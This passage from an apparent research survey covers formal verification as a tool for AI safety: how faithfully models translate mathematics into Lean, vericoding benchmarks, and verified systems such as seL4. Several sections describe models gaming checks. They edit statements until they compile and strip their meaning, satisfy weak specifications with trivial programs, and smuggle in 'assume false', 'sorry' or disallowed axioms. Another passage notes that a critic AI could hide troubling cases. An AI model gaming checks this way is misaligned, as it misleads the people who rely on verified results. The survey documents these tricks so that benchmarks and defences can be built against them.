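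After that, the two models would train together. The translator writes a formal statement, and the prover tries to prove it, perhaps using the informal proof as a sketch. Each successful proof becomes training data for the prover. The translation becomes training data for the translator if the statement has a proof and is also useful for proving other statements, as its informal counterpart is. The second condition is essential for excluding statements like the faulty heater theorem, which has a proof but is useless for showing anything about the room.

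Most of the parts now exist. Zhang and colleagues' agent looks up definitions in Lean's library and searches the web. Several companies and research groups have working translators and provers, and training a prover on its own successful proofs has been common since AlphaProof. The least developed part seems to be feedback from the prover to the translator. DeepMind, for example, translated its million problems first and then trained AlphaProof on the results.

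Researchers use something like the usefulness condition to evaluate translations. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) describes a measure by Kim and colleagues that accepts a translated theorem if all the later theorems that depend on it still compile. The paper also warns that a wrong translation can pass if the later theorems don't use the part that is wrong.

The strongest translators tested in 2026 are general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which know a great deal about the outside world. Dalrymple and colleagues had planned for a reasoning system that would see only mathematics and computer science, and thought it could be fairly safe because it would learn little about anything else. Without that safeguard, users have to rely on the kernel and on their own reading of the statements.

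### Measuring fidelity

The easiest test of a translation to run is whether Lean compiles it. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which describes a pipeline for checking whether theorems are new, shows that a translation can pass this test without capturing the intended mathematics. In the pipeline's first run, all five formalizations were empty files, which compile without errors. After the developers required at least one substantive declaration, the pipeline produced a definition of congruent numbers that consisted of the word `True`.

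Zhang and colleagues measured how often formal translations compile but misstate the original, using 227 statements from four university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for fidelity. Their agent, which runs on GPT-5.2 with search and feedback tools, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% met the full criterion. Three reviewers read all 67 translations that compiled but failed the fidelity threshold, and by majority confirmed that 54 were wrong, nearly a quarter of the test set.

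Feedback from Lean produced much of this gap. Without tools, GPT-5.2 wrote versions that compiled for 54 of the 227 statements, and 45 of those were acceptable. When it could see Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and 127 of those were acceptable. This was a large improvement, but the number that compiled with the wrong meaning rose from 9 to 76. A model that edits a statement until the errors stop can easily remove part of its meaning. A developer who published only the compile rate would count those 76 as successes.

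A stricter test compares the translation with a reference statement. BEq, a common version of this test, requires Lean-checked proofs that each statement implies the other. Passing is strong evidence that the translation is correct if the reference is right, but a correct translation may fail because the search didn't find a proof. Zhang and colleagues tried BEq on 183 pairs of accepted translations, with one member of each pair confirmed by an expert. It certified all 46 pairs that used the same encoding but only 67 of the 137 that expressed the claim differently.

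Reference statements can also be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 warnings. They certified 398 of these as real defects, such as theorems with counterexamples or contradictory assumptions. These counts are not error rates, because a problem that appears in several variants can be counted more than once.

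Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, corrected more than 300 formal statements in the miniF2F contest benchmark. They also ran translators and provers together on the original version. With the best pair, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the 244 test problems, but only 49.2% had a proof of the actual contest problem. Most of the other accepted proofs were for much simpler versions of the problems.

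The same team tested how reliable language models are as judges. When the Herald translator got 128 attempts at each problem, an LLM judge passed 97.5% of the test problems, while human readers passed 62.7%. For the Kimina translator, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%. With one attempt per problem, the LLM judge was stricter than the human readers, passing 58.6% of Kimina's translations against their 88.1%. The judge probably passed more problems than the humans did at 128 attempts because each attempt gave it another chance to accept a wrong translation. Translators, unlike provers, have no kernel to filter out bad attempts.

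Human review is the best measure available, though it is slow and imperfect. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, three reviewers graded 59 translations by Harmonic's Aristotle, and a majority judged 47 of them faithful. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. In two other translations, the majority missed errors that Lean later confirmed, including a missing assumption that $a \le b$. *MathAtlas* (2026) points out that earlier work on fidelity did not test definitions, which is a serious gap because safety specifications consist largely of them.

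The table gives the best figures from these two studies under each measure. The test sets differ in difficulty, so the rows don't form a ranking of systems.

| Measure | System | Test set | Passed | Did not pass | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 | 227 textbook statements | 96.0% | 4.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Proven equivalent to a confirmed translation | Variants of a GPT-5.2 agent, 2026 | 183 pairs, all already accepted | 61.7% | 38.3% (undecided) | Zhang and colleagues |
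| Automated judge | Kimina, 128 attempts, 2025 | 244 contest problems, in a corrected version | 99.6% | 0.4% | Ospanov and colleagues |
| Human readers | Kimina, 128 attempts, 2025 | 244 contest problems, in a corrected version | 91.0% | 9.0% | Ospanov and colleagues |
| Compiles and GPT-5.2 accepts | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 | 227 textbook statements | 83.3% each | 16.7% each | Zhang and colleagues |
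| Majority of three human reviewers | Aristotle, 2026 | 59 textbook statements | 80% | 20% | Zhang and colleagues |

The 83.3% for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is a large advance over the 20.7% that GPT-5.2 reached under the same conditions. The newer models' score may also be too low. GPT-5.2, which judged the translations, rejected 54 of theirs that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed those rejections, with access to Lean, and classified only four as translation errors. They attributed 32 to mistakes by the judge and the rest to flawed textbook statements or to both. Counting the 32 as correct would raise the score to about 90%. But Opus was partly reviewing its own work, nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and GPT-6 Astra and Opus may both have seen the textbooks in training.

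Judges become less informative as translators improve. Let $e$ be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, $m$ the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of correct ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}.$$

Suppose $m$ and $f$ are both 10%. If 30% of translations are wrong, 79% of the judge's rejections are real errors. If only 1% are wrong, the figure drops to 8%, and people who check the rejections will spend most of their time on correct translations.

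For a safety case, the wrong translations that the judge accepts matter more. With the same 10% error rates, and with 1% of translations wrong, about one in 900 accepted translations is wrong. A specification of 100 accepted statements would then have about an 11% chance of containing at least one error, if the errors are independent. Not every such error would be dangerous, but 11% is far above the one-in-a-million figures that people hope to reach for power grids. A better prover can't reduce this chance of error.

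### What people wrote and what Gauss wrote

Gauss, an agent built by the company Math, Inc., has produced some of the largest formalizations so far. In September 2025, *Gauss* (Lichtman and Han, 2025) presented the agent's Lean proof of the strong form of the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number and bounds the error tightly. The mathematicians Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao had set this as a challenge in January 2024. The proof has about 25,000 lines and 1,100 theorems and definitions. According to Math, Inc., Gauss wrote most of the statements and proofs, while people supplied some scaffolding and reviewed key lemmas. Loeffler and Stoll mention that Song and Yao had already announced a similar formal proof in Isabelle, with the classical error bound.

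The division of labour is easier to see in the sphere-packing project. The sphere-packing problem is to find how densely equal balls can fill space. In 2016, Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest arrangement in eight dimensions places the centres on a highly symmetric grid, the $E_8$ lattice. She and Sidharth Hariharan launched a project in March 2024 to formalize her proof. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that people wrote the definitions, the main theorem statement and a detailed blueprint of the argument. The project had about 20,000 lines of Lean when Gauss took over.

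Gauss filled in all the missing proofs in five days, bringing the total to 80,000 lines, which a later cleanup reduced to 60,000. The project team had expected this work to take another six months, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026). Lean's kernel checked the whole proof. The mathematicians found the code repetitive, with separate proofs of facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. As of their 2026 report, they were still comparing it with the intended argument. That comparison matters for understanding and maintaining the proof, but it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

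Readers can learn what the project proved without reading all 60,000 lines, because the main theorem fits on one line, `SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density`, and its meaning depends on a short set of definitions. A packing is a set of centres with a minimum separation. Each centre has a ball whose radius is half that separation. The density is the share of space that the balls fill in the limit, and the packing constant is the highest density of any packing.

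A small slip in these definitions could still have spoiled the theorem. The project correctly defines each ball's radius as half the separation. If someone had left out "half", the radius for the $E_8$ packing would have been $\sqrt{2}$. Every point of eight-dimensional space lies within distance 1 of the lattice, so the balls would have overlapped and covered the whole space. Both sides of the equation would then have equaled 1, making the theorem true and much easier to prove, but unrelated to Viazovska's discovery. Her theorem also gives the density as $\pi^4/384$, about 25%. Including this number, which the one-line Lean statement omits, would have exposed such a slip at once.

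Gauss had less help with the corresponding theorem in 24 dimensions. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that the company gave Gauss only the published paper, and that it produced around 120,000 lines of code, which have since passed verification. Gauss could presumably reuse the eight-dimensional project's definition of packings, which covered any number of dimensions, but it would still have had to formalize the Leech lattice, which replaces $E_8$ in 24 dimensions. The 24-dimensional result is therefore better evidence of automatic translation than the eight-dimensional one, which is mostly evidence of automatic proof. Both are results on real artefacts by the standard used here, and they are no longer isolated cases. *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, by Aanegola, Alfarano and colleagues, presents a similar project on the theorem that infinitely many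 pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other.

### Requirements with no reference statement

Sphere packing has a published theorem and a community of experts who agree on what it means, but most requirements for software and machines have neither. Even "keep the room below 25 °C" doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the thermometer, the average of the room or the warm corner above the heater. Experts in Lean can't settle that from the sentence alone.

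Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the translation of such requirements "intent formalization" and distinguishes it from autoformalization, which aims at full fidelity to a complete text. In his example, one user who asks to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] may want [1, 2, 3, 4], while another may want [1, 3, 4]. A formal specification forces a choice between them. The specification can be a few example tests, a condition that the program checks as it runs, a logical contract that a verifier proves for all inputs, or a complete description from which a tool generates the code.

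Only the user can say whether the specification is right, so Lahiri looks for partial tests that need less of the user's time. One method starts with example inputs and their correct outputs. The tester checks that the specification accepts every correct output, then replaces each output with a wrong one and counts how many the specification rejects. Lahiri calls accepting correct outputs soundness and rejecting wrong ones completeness, although *Contrapuntal Languages* swaps the two terms.

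This method would catch the faulty heater theorem. The statement accepts a correct reading of 22, but it still accepts the reading when the tester changes it to 40. The method has also caught mistakes by experts. Reviewers had rated a specification for finding the common elements of two lists as strong, but it only required that everything in the result appear in both lists, so an empty result always satisfied it.

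The TiCoder system generates several candidate programs, looks for an input on which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. If the task is to find the common elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, every program that keeps repeats is ruled out. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it.

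As Lahiri acknowledges, these are mostly benchmark results on small, self-contained functions. Real software has side effects and concurrent parts, and he asks what a specification would look like for a machine-learning pipeline. One exception is 3DGen, which has turned prose standards for network protocols into formal descriptions and then into verified parsers for 20 standard formats. However, such standards are unusually precise, and they exist before anyone starts to formalize them. Work on other kinds of document is at an earlier stage. Miyazono (2025), in *Atlas Computing updates*, announced a grant to prototype tools that generate and validate specifications from descriptions of cryptography, with the hope of extending them to other policies.

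### Who judges the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues are optimistic about specifications because AI systems could propose them, criticize them and generate cases where two candidates differ. There is now some evidence for each. Lahiri reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection of Java projects. The AI reviewers in *Beyond Compilation* caught errors that most human reviewers missed, and TiCoder finds cases where candidates differ.

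This could help people who can't read Lean, such as the landlord in the heater example. A critic model could find the controller that meets the original specification by never switching the heater on, simulate a January night, and show the landlord that the indoor temperature falls to −3 °C. The landlord would reject this, and the model could propose a minimum temperature. Judging such an example is much easier than reading a formula, and a model could produce hundreds of them overnight.

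A person still has to confirm that the formal statement says what was intended, and a second AI model can't fully take over that job. *Beyond Compilation* reports that Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, but cautions that this is not independent confirmation, because different language models tend to make the same errors. People aren't fully reliable either. Developers using TiCoder still misjudged about one program in six.

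Approving a specification by looking at examples also has the weakness of testing, because people's confidence that it is the right specification rests on a sample. A critic that searches for troubling cases will choose better examples than random selection would, but it can still miss the case that matters, and an untrustworthy critic could avoid showing it. For high-risk systems, people still need to read the formal definitions. The framework's own scale reflects this at level S5, where AI systems write the parts of a specification and people audit all of them.

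No single user's intentions determine what the specification for a power grid or a hospital should require. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. AI models could inform that deliberation by showing people what each draft would permit, such as which neighbourhoods would lose power first in a shortage. The people affected may still disagree about which draft is acceptable, and until they agree, there is no intended meaning to formalize.

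## Benchmarks of AI-written programs with proofs

Researchers use the term "vericoding" for when a language model writes a program from a formal specification and proves that the program meets it. Published success rates for this kind of work range from under 1% to 96%, mostly because the tests have different requirements.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

A programmer who wants to sort a list of whole numbers might write the following in Dafny:

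```dafny
predicate Ordered(s: seq<int>) {
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
}

method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures Ordered(r)
{
  r := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is a postcondition, a statement that must hold whenever the method finishes. It requires that no number in the output be larger than a later one. The body returns the empty list for every input. Dafny accepts it because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

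The specification also has to say that the output contains the numbers from the input, which is easy to get slightly wrong. If it only requires the two lists to have the same length, a program can return a list of zeros. If it requires every number in one list to appear in the other, a program can turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. The right condition compares multisets, which ignore order but count repeats: `ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)`. The empty-list program now fails on every input except the empty list, and the programmer needs a real algorithm, such as insertion sort:

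```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures Ordered(r)
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
{
  r := [];
  var n := 0;
  while n < |a|
    invariant 0 <= n <= |a|
    invariant Ordered(r)
    invariant multiset(r) == multiset(a[..n])
  {
    r := Insert(r, a[n]);
    assert a[..n+1] == a[..n] + [a[n]];
    n := n + 1;
  }
  assert a[..n] == a;
}
```

`Insert` is a helper method, with its own specification and proof, that puts one number in its place in an ordered list. The `invariant` lines require that, at the start of each iteration, `r` is in order and holds exactly the first `n` numbers of `a`. Dafny has to prove that this holds initially, when `r` is empty and `n` is 0, that each insertion preserves it, and that it implies both postconditions once `n` reaches the end of the list.

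Dafny's solver does that reasoning, but somebody has to supply the invariants. The `assert` lines are hints too, and state facts that a reader would find obvious, such as that the first `n+1` numbers are the first `n` numbers followed by one more.

### Four tasks behind the headlines

The easiest task is to add hints to finished code. For the sorting program, a model would get everything except the `invariant` and `assert` lines and would have to put them back. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) sets this task for 782 Dafny programs, which total about 53,000 lines of code. The files don't mark where the missing lines belong.

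When a model writes code from a formal specification, it gets only the `ensures` lines and must write the body and the hints. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 specifications for this task: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and 7,141 in Lean. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2024 position paper, worked on both this benchmark and DafnyBench. *Proving the Coding Interview* (Dougherty and Mehta, 2025) sets a similar task but also provides a prose description. Its benchmark, FVAPPS, has 4,715 Lean files, each with a function to write and theorems to prove about it.

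Writing a specification, such as turning "sort this list" into `ensures` lines, is a separate skill from writing code or proofs. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) scores all three separately on 189 Lean problems. OpenAI's o3, the best model when VERINA was released, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the problems and a correct specification for 52.3%, but its proof success rate was only 4.9%.

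*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets the hardest task, which starts from a prose description. It adapts 161 exercises from HumanEval, a well-known set of Python problems. For each exercise, the model writes a specification and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification, then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. The best systems at release completed one of the 161 problems, which was to add two integers.

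### Scores at release and since

Researchers have since tested newer models on most of these benchmarks. Bursuc and colleagues ran 2025 models on DafnyBench and FVAPPS. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER with coding agents, which can edit a Lean file, read the errors and search the library for useful lemmas. The latest score on VERINA's proofs comes from *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), which presents a prover for proofs about programs.

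| Test set | Size and language | Source of problems | Task | Best score at release | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, June 2024 | 782, Dafny | GitHub and two earlier benchmarks | Add hints to finished code | 67.8% (Claude 3 Opus) | 89.2% (Claude Opus 4.1, Bursuc and colleagues) |
| FVAPPS, February 2025 | 4,715, Lean | Coding-interview puzzles | Code and proofs from a specification and prose | 30% of 406 theorems (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 38.0% of 4,006 whole problems (GPT-5, Bursuc and colleagues) |
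| VERINA, May 2025 | 189, Lean | Earlier Dafny benchmarks and student work | Code, specification and proof, separately or together | Proofs: 4.9% in one attempt (o3), 20.1% with 64 rounds of feedback. End to end: 3.2% | Proofs: 68.8% (*Goedel-Code-Prover*) |
| CLEVER, May 2025 | 161, Lean | HumanEval | Everything, from prose | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 (Sosso and colleagues) |
| Vericoding benchmark, September 2025 | 12,504, in Dafny, Verus and Lean | Earlier benchmarks and library documentation | Code and proof from a specification | Dafny 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1), Verus 30.9% and Lean 17.9% (GPT-5) | As at release |

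The abstract of the vericoding paper gives higher figures of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, and a rise on DafnyBench from 68% to 96% in about a year. All but the 68% count a task as solved if any of the tested models solved it, so the DafnyBench rise compares one model in 2024 with a group of models in 2025. For the best single model in each year, the rise was from 68% to 89%.

DafnyBench also has a high baseline, because Dafny verifies 26.9% of the programs without hints. Among the programs that needed hints, Claude 3 Opus solved at least 56% and Claude Opus 4.1 at least 85%.

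### Why Dafny scores are higher than Lean scores

The main reason is that a model has to write much less of the proof in Dafny. An average DafnyBench program is about 1,900 characters long and has about 260 characters of hints, and the solver does the rest. Lean has some automation, but a model has to write out the argument itself. For the sorting program, the model would need one induction to show that inserting a number keeps the list ordered, and another to show that the insertion neither loses nor duplicates a number. *Goedel-Code-Prover* reports an average of 130 to 167 lines of proof and 8 to 17 extra lemmas per solved problem, depending on the benchmark. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark that sets the same classical algorithms in all three languages, describes a "syntax barrier" in Dafny and Verus and a "search barrier" in Lean.

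Verus also relies on a solver, but its programs use Rust's machine integers. Dafny's `int` has no upper limit, so summing a list can't overflow, whereas a Verus program that sums 32-bit numbers into a 32-bit total must prove that the total fits. Verus also has separate types for specifications and running code, which models often confuse. Bursuc and colleagues add that Verus is newer than Dafny, so models have seen less of it.

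For Lean, they suspect that models have trained mostly on proofs about mathematics rather than code. They also gave each model only five attempts on most tasks, whereas a person writing Lean sees the state of the proof after every step.

Some of the gap comes from how the researchers built the benchmark. In Lean, 603 of the 2,361 tasks use a new feature for reasoning about step-by-step programs, and all the models together solved only 7.6% of them. Without those tasks, the combined Lean score would be about 33% instead of 27%. On the HumanEval problems, the models together solved 93% in Dafny and 8% in Lean, but the Lean versions come from CLEVER, and Thakur and colleagues wrote those specifications to make the answer hard to copy. On VERINA's problems, the models together solved 87% in Dafny, 47% in Verus and 25% in Lean, but the Dafny and Verus versions are machine translations of the Lean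 originals and may be easier to satisfy. Dafny was very probably the easiest language for 2025 models, but these results don't show exactly how much easier.

Lean's disadvantage also seems to have been partly temporary. In the CLEVER audit, the best agent proved programs correct for 92.3% of the problems with sound reference specifications.

### Specifications that are too weak or reveal the answer

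A trivial program similar to the empty-list program also satisfies the theorems for one FVAPPS problem. The problem asks for the minimum cost of winning every vote in an election, where each voter either takes a bribe or votes for free once enough others have joined. Dougherty and Mehta gave a person ten hours to work on it, and that person finished the function but none of the proofs. Thakur and colleagues show that a program that always returns 0 satisfies all four theorems. The theorems require only that the cost be at least zero and no more than the sum of all the bribes, and that it be zero in two special cases.

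Dougherty and Mehta checked their files by running a solution to each puzzle against unit tests and then trying the theorems on random inputs. Of the 4,715 files, 1,083 passed everything. These checks remove theorems that a correct program would violate, but not those that a wrong program would also satisfy. Bursuc and colleagues left out the unit tests when they ran GPT-5 on FVAPPS, so its 38% may include programs like the one that returns 0.

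Bursuc and colleagues checked their own benchmark by having a language model compare each translated specification with its source, and by reading five successful solutions for every language and source. Roughly a quarter of the successes they read solved a different problem from the intended one, because the specification was too weak (about 9%) or the translation was poor (another 15%).

Ye and colleagues tested VERINA's specifications by altering correct examples, much as Lahiri describes. They made at least three incorrect versions of each example, except where the output can only be true or false, and the reference specifications reject them all. An incorrect output that drops a number would have exposed the flaw in the first sorting specification.

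A specification can also contain the solution. If the sorting specification contained a definition of merge sort and required the output to equal its result, a model could copy the definition into the program, and the proof would be trivial. Thakur and colleagues saw GPT-4o do this with a problem about palindromes. For CLEVER they therefore wrote specifications as logical statements that Lean can't run as code. Each problem's specification took about 25 minutes to write and another 15 to review. Ye and colleagues likewise wrote specifications that can't be used directly as programs. Bursuc and colleagues marked some functions in Dafny and Verus as "ghost", so that proofs can use them but running code can't, which they call a partial remedy.

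Despite this care, CLEVER is unreliable. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. Many of the references were too permissive, for example because they left the behaviour on invalid inputs open. Another 13 problems have prose descriptions with more than one defensible reading, but CLEVER accepts only one. In its first run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 147 specifications that were counted as valid in the audit, but it proved only 59 equivalent to the reference. A missing proof of equivalence is weak evidence of a bad specification in any case. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) makes the same point about its own runs on VERINA and CLEVER.

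The score of 59 out of 161 in the table therefore reflects CLEVER's faults at least as much as the agents' limits. The three agents succeeded end to end on 75% to 96% of the problems with sound specifications. The upper figure depends partly on the agents' own judgement of which specifications are valid, although the researchers inspected those judgements for the strongest agent.

### File safety without a user-written specification

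Proof-carrying code completions, a prototype coding assistant for Dafny, does not ask the user for a specification. Its case study concerns path traversal, a common weakness in programs that open files. For example, a program might find a report by adding a file name that a visitor typed to the path of its reports folder. If the visitor types `../../passwords`, the program opens a file outside that folder that it should not open.

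The tool's designers decide in advance which functions are dangerous and which preconditions must hold before a program calls them, for instance that the path stays inside an allowed folder. When a user asks for code, the tool attaches these preconditions to every dangerous call, and the language model has to return the code together with a proof of each one. Dafny can then check the proof on the user's computer, so the user doesn't have to trust the model or write any logic. In the case study, the model produced code that provably avoids path traversal in one attempt, using about 3,350 tokens. GPT-4's Python code didn't offer that guarantee.

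A program that opens no files would pass this check, just as the empty list passed the first sorting specification. That matters much less here, because the rule only has to prevent a particular harm, and a user will soon notice if the program does nothing. Safety rules are therefore better suited to automatic generation than full specifications are. Someone still has to list the dangerous functions correctly, and it is hard to estimate from one weakness in one language how long that list would be for a large program.

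### Proofs that smuggle in an assumption

Verification languages let programmers assume a fact and prove it later. In Dafny, the line `assume false` makes everything after it provable, so with that line at the top, even the empty-list program would pass verification against the full sorting specification. Lean's `sorry` has the same effect, as does an extra axiom that states the desired conclusion.

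Every benchmark has some defence against this. Loughridge and colleagues reject solutions that contain `assume false` or the attribute that switches verification off, or that alter the preconditions or postconditions. But their published rules don't require the executable code to stay the same, so a model could replace a difficult program with an easier one that meets the same specification. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) prevents this with a tool that blocks any change to the program's logic. Even with that restriction, and with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system reached 86% on DafnyBench, 16 points more than the model alone.

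Bursuc and colleagues check each block of generated text for known tricks before they run the verifier. They also prepared for a subtler trick, where a model opens a comment in one block and closes it in another to comment out the specification between them, but no model tried it.

The rules for accepting proofs can change the score a good deal, and a safety case should use the stricter rules. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports results on 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, a set of software proofs in Lean. In one configuration, an agent based on Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 under the benchmark's own rules, but 89 when the researchers excluded proofs that rely on disallowed axioms.

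### Memorised answers and repeated attempts

DafnyBench is the benchmark whose answers are most likely to be in models' training data, because 556 of its programs come from public GitHub files that contain the hints the test removes. DafnyBench lists the repositories so that developers can exclude them from training, but doing so is voluntary. Ye and colleagues wrote new Lean programs for VERINA, although many of the underlying exercises are widely known. In the vericoding benchmark, 6,174 of the 12,504 tasks are new or newly translated.

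The 2025 results give some reason to think that memorization doesn't fully explain the models' success. When Bursuc and colleagues asked models to write the Dafny programs in DafnyBench from their specifications, the models jointly solved 72%. They solved 83% of a set of newly translated interview puzzles that had been published without Dafny solutions. This is only weak evidence, because the puzzles may be easier and the models had probably seen Python solutions to many of them.

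For most of these scores, models also had several attempts at each problem. Claude 3 Opus had ten tries at each DafnyBench program and saw Dafny's error messages between tries. The best models solved about 54% of the programs on the first try and gained little after the fifth. Dougherty and Mehta allowed up to 50 rounds per theorem. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports 62.1% on a version of CLEVER for step-by-step programs, using 16 parallel agents per problem with up to 32 turns each.

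Each attempt gives a model another chance to find any loophole in a specification, so a benchmark with weak specifications becomes less trustworthy as developers use more computing power on it.

Feedback matters more than the number of attempts. *Goedel-Code-Prover* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest general model tested, proved at most 23.6% of CLEVER's programs correct with 128 independent tries. The agents in the later audit worked in one long session with access to Lean's errors and did far better. The software around the model matters too. On the VeriSoftBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort solved 67 to 70 problems with one agent program and 100 with another.

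### Which tests are saturated

As of late 2026, several of the short tests can no longer separate the best systems. Sosso and colleagues conclude that CLEVER no longer challenges modern agents as its designers intended. Agents without special tools solve 93 to 100 tasks in a 100-task subset of VeriSoftBench, though the full set of 500 may be harder. DafnyBench already left little room for improvement in 2025, with 97% of its programs solved by at least one model. Systems could still improve on VERINA's proofs in March 2026. The vericoding benchmark would need a new run with 2026 models to show whether it can still separate the best systems.

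Newer benchmarks are harder, at least in Verus. VeriContest, published in May 2026, has 946 competition problems with expert-reviewed specifications. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) cites the original results, in which GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the description for 92.18% of the problems but completed the proof for only 13.95% when given the code and specification. VERINA showed the same imbalance a year earlier with a much weaker model.

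The larger limitation is that the programs are short. VERINA's reference programs have a median of 9 lines and a maximum of 38, and most tasks in the vericoding benchmark need fewer than 100 lines. Success in the vericoding experiments fell as solutions got longer. Partly for this reason, *P³* (2026) introduces a Lean benchmark based on real libraries.

Current models can handle more than the short tests require. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes several months of work on difficult algorithms, such as Edmonds' blossom algorithm for pairing up the points of a network. The finished Dafny files run to almost 10,000 lines. The one unfinished algorithm had reached 16,658 lines and 460 lemmas.

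*SeVerus* (2026) measures how much of the surrounding proof an agent can rebuild, which fixed test sets miss. It turns Verus proofs into 60 "quests", and each higher level removes more of the supporting lemmas. GPT-6 Sol solves 52 of the quests up to what the paper calls the root, but only about a third of their levels. In one quest, about the safety of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data on several computers consistent, levels 112 to 223 all depend on the same three lemmas, which need proofs by induction. Whenever Luna, another agent, failed in that range, it failed on exactly those three lemmas and proved the ones that the higher levels had added.

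## Verified components for software in real use

Benchmark programs are mostly short, and nobody depends on them. An operating system or a cryptography library has thousands of lines, and its developers keep changing the code. Before language models could help, people had proved a few such systems correct by hand, and the effort this took is the baseline for judging what AI adds.

### The effort behind seL4

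seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. According to the seL4 Foundation, its developers eliminated the last `sorry` from the proof of its correctness on July 29, 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, reports that the proof ran to 200,000 lines of Isabelle, enough for a stack of paper half a metre high.

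Klein (2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. An abstract specification states what each system call does. An executable specification, which the team derived from a prototype written in Haskell, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third level is the C code that runs. The team proved that the C code does only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows. Engineers can therefore check many properties on the abstract specification, which is about a third as long as the C code, and know that they also hold for the C code.

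Most of the work went into invariants, facts that must hold before and after every system call. They serve the same purpose as the loop invariants in the sorting program, but the team had to prove over 150 of them, and most depend on others. For example, every reference the kernel might use must point to an object of the right type.

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. Nine of these went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into proof work specific to seL4. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof covered 7,500 lines of C, or roughly 700 lines for each of the 11 person-years. Klein expected that proving a second kernel with the same methods would take 6 person-years.

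Verification also found 144 defects in the C code that ordinary use had missed. Student projects and work on a port to another processor had uncovered 16 others before the team began verifying the C in earnest. Most of the 144 were typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one subtler case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but part of the code checked for NULL instead.

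As Klein acknowledges, the theorem assumes that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware are correct. The proof also excluded the kernel's boot code, about 1,200 lines. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that seL4's developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts.

### What the HACMS red teams could do

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software against human attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ended in 2017. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the attackers knew everything about the target vehicle, including its design documents and source code, but had no physical access to it. The programme assumed the hardware was correct and excluded attacks on it.

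A red team of professional penetration testers first spent six weeks testing the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, instructed it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

Researchers then replaced the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, much of it written in Ivory, a language whose restrictions prevent memory errors such as buffer overflows. They proved that the new software is entirely free of such errors, that it drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that every valid message it receives eventually takes effect at the motor controller. The red team had another six weeks with the new version, again with all the source code, and could not break in.

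DARPA then tested the approach on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. Some years later, it invited anyone at the DEF CON hacking convention to attack HACMS software. The programme manager told Air Force Magazine that nobody succeeded.

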